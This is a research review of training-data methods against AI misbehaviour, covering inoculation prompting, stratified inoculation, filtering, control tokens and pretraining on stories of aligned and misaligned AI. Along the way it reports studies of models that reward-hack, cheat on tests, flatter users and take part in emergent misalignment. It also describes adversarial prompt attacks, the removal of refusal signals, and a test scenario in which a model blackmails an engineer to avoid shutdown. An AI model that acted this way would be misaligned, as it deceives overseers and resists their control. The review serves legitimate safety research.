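Tan and colleagues suggest that the request makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. To see how this could work, suppose a model begins its answer in Spanish with probability 0.001 normally and 0.95 after the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". For a Spanish training answer, the loss at that point is 6.9 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. The gradient on the logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability, so it falls from 0.999 to 0.05. If the answer is also in capital letters, which the instruction doesn't mention, training still teaches the model to use capitals.

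Tan and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on mathematics answers in capitalised Spanish. They then evaluated the model with two system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), neither of which asked for Spanish or capitals.

| Request during training | English in capitals, "helpful assistant" prompt | Spanish without capitals, same prompt | English in capitals, "Be concise" added | Spanish without capitals, "Be concise" added |
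|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| For Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| For capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

The model trained without a request learned both habits together. Each inoculated model could produce a combination that never appeared in its training data. However, adding "Be concise" to the test prompt more than doubled one model's success, so a result from one test prompt may not hold for others.

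Another experiment suggests that the request's effect depends on what the model already associates with it. Tan and colleagues first taught the model that a character called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish. They then fine-tuned it on German answers with the system prompt "You are Alice." Afterwards, the model still answered in Spanish when prompted as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, it answered in German as Bob too. The fine-tuning prompt was the same in both runs, so the earlier training about Alice must have made the difference. A similar experiment with capital letters and Spanish worked well for one character but only weakly for the other.

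Wichers and colleagues found that requests that drew more bad behaviour from the original model usually worked better as inoculation. The correlations were 0.90 in one setting, 0.69 in another and 0.57 in two more, where they account for only about a third of the variation. In another case, none of the requests made the original model cheat, yet inoculation still reduced cheating after training. The requests can't have made cheating less surprising at the start of that run. Perhaps the model first learned to connect the request with cheating, and training then put less pressure on its default behaviour.

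Some results also depend on single words. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write lists of numbers while instructed to love owls. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on these lists raised the share of answers naming the owl as its favourite animal from about 10 to 25 per cent. Adding an instruction to hate owls during fine-tuning prevented this rise, but an instruction to love birds did not. The researchers suspect that the word "owl" matters more than the meaning of the instruction.

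### Effects on cheating, toxicity and broader misconduct

Wichers and colleagues tried the method on four kinds of fault:

| Model and task | Fault in the training examples | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B, programming | Every solution cheats on the visible test | With two of four requests, the model solved more problems correctly than before fine-tuning |
| Llama 3 8B, rating restaurant reviews | Reviews that mention ambience always have high ratings | The best request recovered most of the lost accuracy |
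| Gemma 2B, mathematics | The assistant always praises and agrees with the user | Most requests to treat the user as correct reduced agreement with wrong answers |
| Qwen 2 7B, replies on Reddit | Replies are persuasive but toxic | Four of five requests lowered harassment scores |

The harassment scores were lower than those of a model trained without a request and given a safety instruction only when it was used. Asking for a "very mean and disrespectful response" worked better than asking for a harassing one, while asking for a reply that would trigger a moderation service didn't work. Wording also mattered in the mathematics task, where "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much more effective than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". In preliminary tests on programming and Reddit replies, inoculation seemed to weaken as training went on.

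Tan and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may express hostility to humans. Inoculation with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced this effect for three datasets, including one of insecure code. But the model trained on insecure code still wrote it when tested without the instruction, perhaps because the instruction described general malice and not bad code.

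The forum post *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports a harder test, using a dataset of more realistic cheating. Simple requests for bad behaviour did not cleanly reduce misbehaviour. The only request that eventually worked borrowed heavily from the prompt that had generated the dataset.

### Reinforcement learning and recontextualization

Both original papers covered only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and is trained to produce more of those that score well. Flawed scoring can reward cheating, known as reward hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, told a model during training that this cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to broader misalignment.

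A model asked to cheat during reinforcement learning may cheat more, because it reads the request while writing its answers. *Recontextualization mitigates specification gaming without modifying the specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having the model write its answers under an instruction that discourages cheating, then training it on them as if the instruction had allowed cheating. If an answer still cheats, the cheating can be attributed to the permissive instruction. According to Tan and colleagues, this method can reduce the exploitation of flawed scoring.

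### The objection that any fixed prompt would help

An inoculated model is trained with one prompt and used with another, so everything it learned, including the good parts, may depend on the training prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), who had also worked on Tan and colleagues' paper, call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*.

In an invented example, a good habit and a bad habit each appear in 80 per cent of a model's answers after ordinary fine-tuning. If every training example instead begins with an irrelevant sentence, both rates are 50 per cent when the trained model is prompted without it. If the added sentence requests the bad habit, the bad habit falls to 10 per cent and the good one to 50. A researcher who compared only the first and last models would attribute the bad habit's whole 70-point fall to the request, although any fixed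 sentence would have produced 30 points of it.

Riché and Warncke looked for this effect in seven setups. When they trained a model on playful answers in French, a fixed request for playfulness suppressed the French as well as the playfulness. Irrelevant statements also suppressed some habits. In their emergent misalignment experiments, using one neutral system prompt in training and a different one in testing was often enough to reduce misalignment.

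Replacing the fixed request with thousands of rephrasings makes it harder for the model to tie what it learns to one string of words. With this change, most of the French came back, with only a slight increase in playfulness. The bad behaviour also returned in most other setups, and with insecure code the rephrased request gave no protection against emergent misalignment. But rephrasing may also weaken real inoculation, so this test can't exactly separate inoculation from the effect of tying what the model learns to a fixed request.

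The objection explains only part of the results. In Wichers and colleagues' programming experiment, unrelated instructions worked much worse than requests to cheat. Tan and colleagues found that a description of a coding assistant gave no protection against emergent misalignment unless it mentioned errors in the code. Irrelevant prompts also failed to suppress anything in Riché and Warncke's own version of the Spanish experiment. They conclude that when inoculation works well, it works mainly as intended, but that they can't measure how much of the effect is conditionalization. Each of their data points comes from one training run.

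### Leakage and lost good behaviour

If the training prompt never changes, nothing in the training data shows where the bad behaviour should stop. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested inoculated models under several system prompts. Without a system prompt, one group gave misaligned answers 2 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for models without inoculation. Under some other prompts, the inoculated group's rate rose to 13 per cent. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when it puts the model in an internal state closer to the one produced by the training request.

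Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, tried to reduce both this leakage and the loss of good behaviour. The work began during a research fellowship, and Riché is one of its authors. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, published an early account of it. Their method, stratified inoculation, needs a few examples that show the good behaviour without the bad. These clean examples get a variety of ordinary prompts, and all the others get the request. In Dymkiewicz and colleagues' earlier post on the method, the training mixture for teaching a model French without capitals was:

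| Training examples | Number | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| French in capitals | 3,750 | "You write every response in ALL CAPS" |
| Normal French | About 310 | "Please act as a supportive assistant" or similar |
| Normal French | About 310 | An unrelated statement, such as a fact about snow leopards |
| Normal French | About 310 | "Compose every reply using lowercase letters only" or similar |
| Normal French | About 310 | An order to reject the request for capitals |

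There were only 250 distinct clean examples, so each appeared about five times. The model learns from the ordinary prompts to use French in general, and from the last two kinds that a mention of letter case isn't a reason to write in capitals.

The later paper covers six setups, some teaching harmless habits and others dangerous advice, with models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Stratified inoculation leaked less than ordinary inoculation in every setup and kept more of the good behaviour on average. Repeating the clean examples under the usual request also helped, but not as much, so the varied prompts accounted for part of the improvement.

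Dymkiewicz and colleagues also trained models on clean examples alone, one of the few direct comparisons between marking and filtering. Filtering left only 5 per cent of the examples, and a model trained on these learned much less of the good behaviour. Repeating them to match the original amount of training helped, but in some setups many answers became too poor to score. With 20 times as many different clean examples, training on them alone kept slightly more of the good behaviour than stratified inoculation and leaked less on average. This suggests that marking was useful mainly because clean replacements were scarce.

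In the setups with harmful advice, however, stratified inoculation produced even less emergent misalignment than training on the full set of clean examples. The marked bad examples may have taught the model something about avoiding harm. But stratified inoculation also trained the model to give safe answers after instructions rejecting the harmful behaviour. The clean-data model apparently didn't see those instructions, so they could explain the difference instead.

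Mistakenly putting clean examples under the request did little harm, but mistakenly putting bad examples under ordinary prompts quickly increased leakage. A developer should therefore treat doubtful examples as bad. However, these errors were artificial, and real classifiers make mistakes in patterns. If a classifier flagged nearly every example in one dialect as bad, the model might learn to use that dialect only after the request.

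After stratified inoculation, the request can still trigger the bad behaviour. Replacing up to half of the bad training answers paired with the request with clean ones weakened this effect roughly in proportion. Adding a password to the request made the bad behaviour depend mostly on the password, which a company could remove from users' messages.

Another approach replaces the request with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that carries the bad behaviour during training and is then discarded. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting* reports that, across nine setups, adapters balanced suppressing bad habits and keeping good ones better than requests did, though how much better is uncertain. An adapter can also suppress behaviour that no prompt reliably elicits. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) notes that the original models often didn't give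 harmful advice when asked, possibly because they refused.

### The proposal to give every training text a context

A proposal published a few days before the Center's post would extend inoculation to all training. In pretraining, each document would come after a statement such as a warning that its quality is unknown. In reinforcement learning, the model would be told how reliable the scoring is. A special separator, which only the company running the model could insert, would divide this context from the text. The hope is that the model would learn from bad text without treating it as a guide to its own behaviour.

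Despite the titles, the two ideas are compatible. The proposal's author replied that stratified inoculation is a richer form of the same idea, since the model is also told what kind of example it is reading. Dymkiewicz and colleagues measured their method against several alternatives, but the broader proposal has no experiments.

The results may not carry over to pretraining. Inoculation in fine-tuning protects a default that already exists, but a model at the start of pretraining has none. Its good behaviour would have to come from trusted text or later training, and the proposal suggests including both. An unchanging warning would also not help the model learn which documents to distrust. The proposal acknowledges that a model might simply memorise such a sentence, and calls for varied and more detailed descriptions.

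*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the closest test, moved inoculation to midtraining and used a newly created token to mark a "quarantine" context for unsafe text. But prompts that resembled the training instructions still increased misalignment without the token, and prompts that negated the instruction often did too.

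## Whether the avoidance survives adversarial prompts and later training

A model that avoids toxic text in ordinary use may still write it when someone searches for prompts that elicit it, or after further training for another purpose. In several tests, models trained on marked text resisted both better than ordinary models did, but none of the methods was fully resistant.

### Ten rounds of adversarial prompts

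Korbak and colleagues used another language model, InstructGPT, to attack each of their small pretrained models. In each of ten rounds, InstructGPT wrote new prompts meant to draw out an insult, personal information or badly styled code, guided by the prompts that had worked best so far. The researchers ran this procedure ten times per model and averaged the scores of the replies.

Overall, the models trained with control tokens and those trained with filtering were the most robust. After ten rounds, the control-token model's replies scored up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's on toxicity and personal information. The unlikelihood loss was the most robust method on toxicity by a wide margin, and results on a fixed set of difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts confirmed this. But on personal information it was the least robust, and the only method that wasn't clearly better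 than ordinary training.

The penalty damaged the toxicity model, which may explain part of this difference. That model was very bad at predicting the last word of a passage, and a model that can't continue a sentence sensibly will often fail to complete an insult too. The model penalised for personal information predicted last words as well as the ordinary model did, but lacked this robustness. Korbak and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

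For every method, the scores were still rising after ten rounds, with no sign of levelling off. The experiment therefore measures how quickly each model's behaviour worsens under attack, and a more persistent attacker would probably push all the scores higher. For the tagged model, the researchers also put the "good" token before every adversarial prompt and blocked the "bad" one. The attacker could change neither, but this advantage would disappear if the model's parameters were public.

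### Marking throughout training or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether marking has to begin at the start of pretraining. They took ordinary models that had completed 50 or 90 per cent of their training and used each of their five methods for the rest. The table gives the results for personal information, scored as the number of detected items per character. The scores for the two late starts appear to be for the best of the five methods.

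| When marking was used | Tokens trained with marking | Score | Roughly one item per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 | 770 characters |
| Last 50 per cent | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 | 560 characters |
| Last 10 per cent | 330 million | 0.0023 | 430 characters |

The paper's figure captions show that the run in the last row used 330 million tokens, not the 3.3 billion given in the text. The text also calls marking throughout "two to three times" as effective as marking the last tenth, but these scores differ by a factor of only 1.8. Neither late run matched the model tagged from the start on any of the three tasks.

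The gap also appeared under adversarial prompts. Models trained with tags throughout were always more robust than those trained with tags only for the last tenth of training, and usually more robust than those trained with tags only for the last half. In the personal information test, the model trained with tags throughout took ten rounds of attack to reach the score that a late-tagged model reached after one.

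This comparison doesn't separate timing from quantity, because the late models trained on much less labelled text. Korbak and colleagues link the result to the quantity of feedback. The late models were also at a disadvantage because adding new control tokens to a trained model made its output worse for about the first 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shorter run. But even that run was long for the time. Korbak and colleagues cite fine-tuning budgets of 0.1 to 1.6 per cent of pretraining, so the gap could be larger in practice.

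None of these runs shows whether the avoidance lasts after marking stops. A researcher could check this by tagging the first half of the training text, leaving the second half untagged, and then testing the model with the "good" token.

### Further training on chemistry and mathematics

Minder and colleagues took the five models they had used to test written comments and then trained each finished model further on 60,000 examples of educational chemistry text, which had nothing to do with safety. Before this training, about 2 per cent of direct harmful requests succeeded. Afterwards, between 20 and 60 per cent did, depending on the model. Including comments from the start of pretraining gave no clear protection.

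Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training, equal to 5 per cent of the amount of chemistry data, brought the rate back to about 2 per cent for all five models, including the two that had never seen a comment. A developer who controls the later training can therefore preserve refusals without having marked the pretraining text. Marking would matter more if someone else did the training and left out the safety examples.

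The models' choices on the constitution test and in the moral dilemmas held up better. Chemistry training worsened both for every model, but the two models with comments from the start stayed ahead, and the safety examples reversed most of the decline. The chemistry-trained models could no longer answer with a single letter, so Minder and colleagues had to supply the beginning of each answer. This means the scores before and after chemistry training aren't strictly comparable, but the comparison between the five models is fair.

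They found a similar split when they varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0 to 60 per cent. Including any safety examples sharply reduced harmful answers, with little further reduction beyond 5 per cent, but results on the constitution test and dilemmas barely changed. Refusals seem to depend heavily on recent training, and the choices more on pretraining.

Maini and colleagues saw a similar loss of refusals after they trained their models further on school mathematics. They report only a marginal increase in harmful answers for the models with safety pretraining, but that is true only of the version that used warning tags and Safe Beam Search. Another model was pretrained on rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, without the tags or the search. Its rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to about 20 per cent, roughly half the rate of the model pretrained on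 untouched text.

A test by Minder and colleagues suggests that some of the released SafeLM model's resistance to jailbreaks came from its post-training. SafeLM resisted jailbreaks better than their own small models but refused 33.2 per cent of harmless requests. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's pretrained version, it refused 17.3 per cent of harmless requests and more attacks succeeded.

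### Disabling the refusal signal

Minder and colleagues also tested their models after removing an internal signal that models use to refuse and, separately, after changing the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Either change broke the models' resistance to jailbreaks, and the models trained with comments lost the most resistance. Neither change affected general ability.

Attack success rose more in the models trained with comments. One suggested explanation is that better training on harm may give a model a sharper internal representation of it, which an attacker can find and exploit more easily. This would be a drawback of marking. A simpler explanation is that the models with comments started with lower attack success rates. If one model starts at 15 per cent and another at 20, and both end at 80, the first shows the larger rise even though both end up equally vulnerable.

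The models trained with comments from the start again kept their lead on the constitution test and the dilemmas. Minder and colleagues conclude that values lie deeper in the model than refusals do. But the jailbreak tests score what a model writes, so removing its ability to refuse affects them directly. The constitution test and the dilemmas compare the probabilities of listed actions, and a model can choose well among them without refusing anything. The values may be more durable, but some of the difference could come from how the tests work.

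### Knowledge that stays out

The effects of filtering have lasted much better when the aim was to keep a model ignorant of a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. They tested what the models knew with public multiple-choice questions about less sensitive facts that stand in for dangerous ones.

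The filter removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. On questions that other models couldn't guess from the answer options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43.6 per cent and a filtered one 33.9, where random guessing would score 25. On a test of general knowledge, the unfiltered model scored 45.7 per cent and the filtered one 44.7.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as existing post-training defences. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics. Refusals had eroded similarly in the chemistry and mathematics experiments.

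The filtered models could still use the information when a passage containing it was in the prompt. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, so it worked well alongside filtering, but no combination of defences withstood both a supplied passage and fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very many, since anyone able to run 100 could run several thousand more at little cost. They expect good training text on the subject to be harder to obtain than computing power.

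Late in training, the researchers added documents with deliberate errors about the subject, hoping that false information would work even better than leaving the subject out. This did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores on the knowledge tests. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the questions. If so, even text that teaches no correct facts can reduce the effect of filtering.

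Rathi and Radford found similar durability with medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared deleting whole documents, masking the loss on medical tokens, and replacing those tokens with a placeholder. With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents deleted, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation.

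They then fine-tuned the filtered models on medical text until the models matched an unfiltered one. For comparison, they did the same with a model that had learned medicine normally before undergoing unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining.

| Treatment of medical text | Fine-tuning text needed to catch up, relative to unlearning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining, then unlearning | 1 |
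| Documents deleted | 1.5 |
| Loss masked on medical tokens | 3 |
| Medical tokens replaced with a placeholder | 13 |

Masking was also one of the ways Wang and colleagues kept toxic text in a corpus. Here its effect lasted longer than that of deleting documents, probably because masking also covered medical passages inside documents that the document filter kept. But the masked model could still read the medical words as context, and it relearned the subject with less than a quarter of the text that the placeholder model needed. With all four treatments, larger models needed less fine-tuning to relearn the subject, in proportion to their pretraining, and the decline was steepest for unlearning.

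A control token would not protect dangerous facts from an attacker who has the model's parameters. The model trains on the tagged facts in the ordinary way, so the attacker only needs to elicit them.

### Do tendencies differ from knowledge?

Filtering left lasting gaps in models' knowledge of biology and medicine, but Maini and colleagues found that training only on the safest text made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies because knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. A tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime requires no particular facts, so a model can pick it up from many kinds of text or from a few examples later.

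O'Brien and colleagues tested this explanation by attacking two models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on unfiltered text and one on filtered text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers, and it was much more vulnerable to one kind of prompt attack. Circuit breaking worked well on both. These results fit the explanation, but the comparison with the biology experiment is loose. The two models had 1.7 billion parameters instead of 6.9 billion, they had been trained as assistants, and the test measured whether they complied, not what they knew. O'Brien and colleagues also left out the model trained with warning tags, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly fine-tuning on harmful answers would undo the tags' effect.

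The amount of text also fits the explanation. Liu and colleagues needed only about 650 comments to train a useful anti-expert, whereas 305 million tokens of specialist text failed to restore the missing biology knowledge. But they started from GPT-2, which had already been trained on a great deal of toxic text. A model that had never seen any might take longer to learn. Toxic text is also free and plentiful online, so an attacker could easily find enough.

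Rathi and Radford give another reason toxicity might behave differently. They fine-tuned their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the one trained on unfiltered data, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model trained on filtered documents refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

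This fits their idea that a model can easily detect words it has never trained on, which toxic text rarely contains. If so, the filtered models should have trouble telling one branch of medicine from another, since they have trained on the words of neither. In tests with linear probes, the models did struggle to separate neurology from infectious disease, as predicted.

The results from Minder and colleagues complicate the division between tendencies and knowledge. Preferring an honest action to a deceptive one is also a tendency, but the advantage from early comments survived chemistry training that destroyed much of the models' ability to refuse. Some tendencies may therefore last when a model learns them throughout pretraining, at least when researchers measure them by comparing answer options.

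A controlled test would remove toxic text from one copy of a corpus and medical text from another, train the same network on each, and count the examples needed to restore the missing ability. If the explanation is right, restoring toxicity should take far fewer examples than restoring medical knowledge. A third model, trained on the toxic text with control tokens, would probably need the fewest, because it has already learned to write insults after the "bad" token.

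## Applying labels to stories of AI misbehaviour

Much of the training text about AI systems describes them behaving badly. According to the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, models behave badly partly because they are trained on such text. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (Turner, 2025) describes this hypothesis and suggests remedies, including conditional pretraining, which Korbak and colleagues had used on toxic text. Experiments have since tested the hypothesis, but no published study appears to have labelled stories of AI misbehaviour. The case for labelling them therefore depends on how similar they are to toxic text.

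### From stories about AI to an assistant's behaviour

During pretraining, a model learns what different kinds of character tend to do, including the AI characters in novels, news reports and research papers. A developer later tells it "You are an AI assistant", and the model predicts what such a character would do. If "misaligned" means contrary to what developers and users intend, then

p(misaligned act | AI) = Σ p(misaligned act | character) × p(character | AI)

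where the sum runs over the AI characters the model has learned. Suppose 30 per cent of them are schemers who hide a failed test nine times in ten, and the rest hide it one time in ten. A model that copied this mix would hide the test 34 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1). Post-training should make the schemers less likely, but perhaps not in situations it never covered.

Turner wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, compare remedies on a small scale and then persuade a company to try the best ones at large scale. In the comments, one reader objected that a very capable AI would rediscover deception without any stories. The reader also wanted to use AI to make later systems safe, which requires it to know how such systems fail. The reply, apparently from Turner, was that the argument concerns whether text about deceptive AIs makes a model more likely to deceive,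 not whether the model knows what deception is. If both are right, labels have an advantage over filtering, because a labelled corpus keeps the information about how AI systems fail.

Another reader doubted that fiction matters so much. Turner had cited a passage about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as influencing a model's answer about self-preservation. The reader thought the next most influential passage showed that the model understood self-preservation without any AI story. Turner added a note asking people to intervene in AI training rather than in human conversations about the risks.

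An earlier forum post, *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, proposed extending Korbak and colleagues' tokens to misconduct. Tags such as "deceit", "powerseeking" and "criminality" would enclose matching passages in the training text. During generation, the developer would record how likely the model was to write each tag, then block it. The developer could treat a rising probability for "deceit" as a warning that the model was about to write something it had learned to class as a lie. Maini and colleagues later used their warning token in much the same way.

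Unlike Turner's proposal, which concerns what models learn from descriptions of AI, this one mainly concerns what they learn from human misconduct. Its writer acknowledges that somebody has to list the kinds of misconduct in advance, that a skilled attacker could probably get around the tags, and that an AI much more capable than people might invent misconduct that no human text describes.

### Adding good and bad AI stories to pretraining

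Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They varied only the text about AI. For two of the versions, they added synthetic documents, such as mock news reports, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faces a dilemma and chooses well or badly. These made up about 1 per cent of the training tokens.

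To measure misalignment, they wrote 4,174 questions with two possible actions each, using Claude Opus 4.5 and published texts on AI safety. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the current model's goals. The synthetic documents covered the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, with about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad documents for each. No synthetic documents covered the 1,503 questions based on a textbook, so these questions test whether the effect carries over to new situations. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

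| Version | Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned stories | As found, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned stories | As found, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The aligned stories had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence that bad stories do harm is weaker. Tice and colleagues averaged the results over both orders of the answers, so a model that guessed or always chose the first answer would score 50 per cent. A rise from 45 to 51 per cent could therefore mean that the model had become less certain, not that it tended to misbehave. There was no rise on the textbook questions.

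The misaligned stories had a larger effect on the pretrained models, however, when they came late in training. An earlier draft of *Alignment Pretraining* reported 61 per cent, clearly above chance, for models trained on the stories only in midtraining.

The filtered model's lower scores also support the hypothesis, but the filter removed far more than stories of misconduct. It used a word list to find text about AI in general and about menacing non-human characters, and it flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data. Knowing little about AI of any kind would by itself have moved the model's score towards 50, but the model may have improved by relying instead on what it had learned about how people should act.

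Tice and colleagues conclude that adding good stories matters more than removing bad ones. Doing both worked slightly better still, and a model trained on filtered text with aligned stories added chose the misaligned action about 4 per cent of the time on both sets of questions. Keeping the existing text about AI therefore brought no benefit on this test, although the differences are small and each result comes from a single training run.

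In many of the aligned stories, the AI considers the misaligned action and then rejects it, so the story contains both the temptation and a judgement on it. This makes them similar to Maini and colleagues' rewritten documents. But the aligned stories also closely matched the test questions, and stories that didn't match them worked less well. One such set added a kind and steadfast AI companion to public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*.

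Another set, of 28,872 stories, came closer to using a label. The stories included a virtuous character whose name was a newly created token, and the researchers then told the model that it was this character. The model made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on unfiltered text, but it had also trained on filtered text, which could explain the improvement. The experiment doesn't show what a "bad" label would do, because the token marked a good character rather than bad text.

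### What remained after post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained with aligned stories. Aligned stories lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

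After post-training, the model trained on stories of misaligned AI throughout pretraining was less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues compare this with the 4chan experiments, in which exposure to toxic text made a model easier to correct. But when the stories came only near the end of training, some of the harm remained after post-training. An experiment on labels would therefore have to place labelled and unlabelled stories at the same point in training, or the timing could hide the labels' effect.

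Aligned stories didn't prevent emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on a narrow fault. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) gives tentative evidence that bad examples in pretraining can make such misalignment spread further. Increasing the share of bad examples in an artificial dataset from 32.5 to 100 per cent roughly doubled the spread to other subjects on the hardest task, from about 7 to 15 per cent, but made little difference on the easiest task.

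Tice and colleagues also claimed in their draft that harmless further training returned models to the tendencies they had learned before post-training. They withdrew the claim in a note after repeating the test with about a hundred times as much data.

### Reinforcement learning and more realistic tests

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Korbak and a new group of colleagues tried Tice and colleagues' documents on a larger model and tested it in situations more realistic than multiple-choice questions. They started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 aligned documents (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of misaligned documents, while a third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and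 reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't mask the effect of the documents.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues' questions | Aligned documents best, misaligned documents worst, but with smaller gaps than in the original study |
| Seven chat tests, including blackmail and deception | Similar scores for both kinds of document on five tests, with one win each on the others |
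| Tests of scheming and cheating with tools | No significant difference between the three models on average |

On the questions, the gap was smaller for the textbook set than for the article set, and the harm from misaligned documents, which describe badly behaved AIs, tended to disappear with further training. On the chat tests, the model trained on aligned documents, which describe well-behaved AIs, was less prone to blackmail, but the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. In the tests with tools, the aligned documents gave the best results on falsifying logs and the worst on checking long documents. Reinforcement learning changed the scores on most of the chat tests more than the choice of documents did.

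Models trained on either kind of document did at least as well on every chat test as the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment failures makes them more prominent to the model, however the stories end, and that this may help it learn good behaviour later. A fourth model trained on 340 million tokens about another subject would show whether the subject mattered. OpenAI also mentions control sequences as one way to put bad data in context, but didn't try them.

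Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic got a more lasting effect in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained Claude models on documents about the company's constitution for Claude and on stories about admirable AIs. In a scenario where the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, this training lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, the gains from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

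The two results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic's documents described a named assistant's character and the reasons for its choices, and the later reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI's documents described AIs in general, and the later training didn't reward acting like the well-behaved ones. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found that documents can change what a model learns from later training. Two models given the same alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of the intended assistant they had read beforehand. Minder and colleagues likewise found, in their work on written comments, that post-training has to continue what pretraining began.

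Results from Tice and colleagues and from OpenAI show what happens when a developer adds or removes training stories about misaligned AI. Neither group tagged the stories, so their results don't show whether tags would change what a model learns from them.

### A slur and a report of misconduct

Developers rarely want a model to write a slur, which is bad text in itself, but a report that an AI hid a failed test is good text about a bad act. A classifier for misconduct therefore has to judge the act, who is speaking and what the speaker thinks of the act, as these invented examples show.

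| Text | Act | Speaker's stance | Suitable label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot." | Insult | Hostile | Bad |
| "The AI hid the failed test, and an auditor found out." | Deception | Reports it | Good |
| "A smart AI would hide the failed test." | Deception | Approves | Bad |
| "All tests passed." (an AI's log entry) | Deception, if a test failed | Conceals it | Depends on the rest of the story |

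*How to Control an LLM's Behavior* covers part of this problem. Its classifier would mark sentences in which someone deceives or recommends deception, but not those that warn against it. Hartmann and colleagues' audit found that toxicity classifiers struggle with that distinction. The last example is even harder to classify, because the lie reads exactly like an honest log entry.

A developer with a perfect classifier would still face a difficult choice. In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000 stories about AI, the AI behaves well in 400 and misbehaves in 600. Of those 600, 450 report or condemn the misconduct and 150 approve of it.

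| What gets the "bad" tag | Stories left after "good" | Share of these in which the AI misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 60% |
| Approval of misconduct | 850 | 53% |
| Any misconduct | 400 | 0% |

Tagging by stance keeps the honest reports but hardly changes the picture of AI that the model learns, so if the hypothesis is right, most of the harm would remain. Tagging by act produces a much better picture, but AIs never misbehave in the text that follows the "good" token. A model that always writes after this token might be poor at describing another system's misconduct, or reluctant to admit its own. This conflict is smaller for toxic text, because most of an assistant's work doesn't require writing insults.

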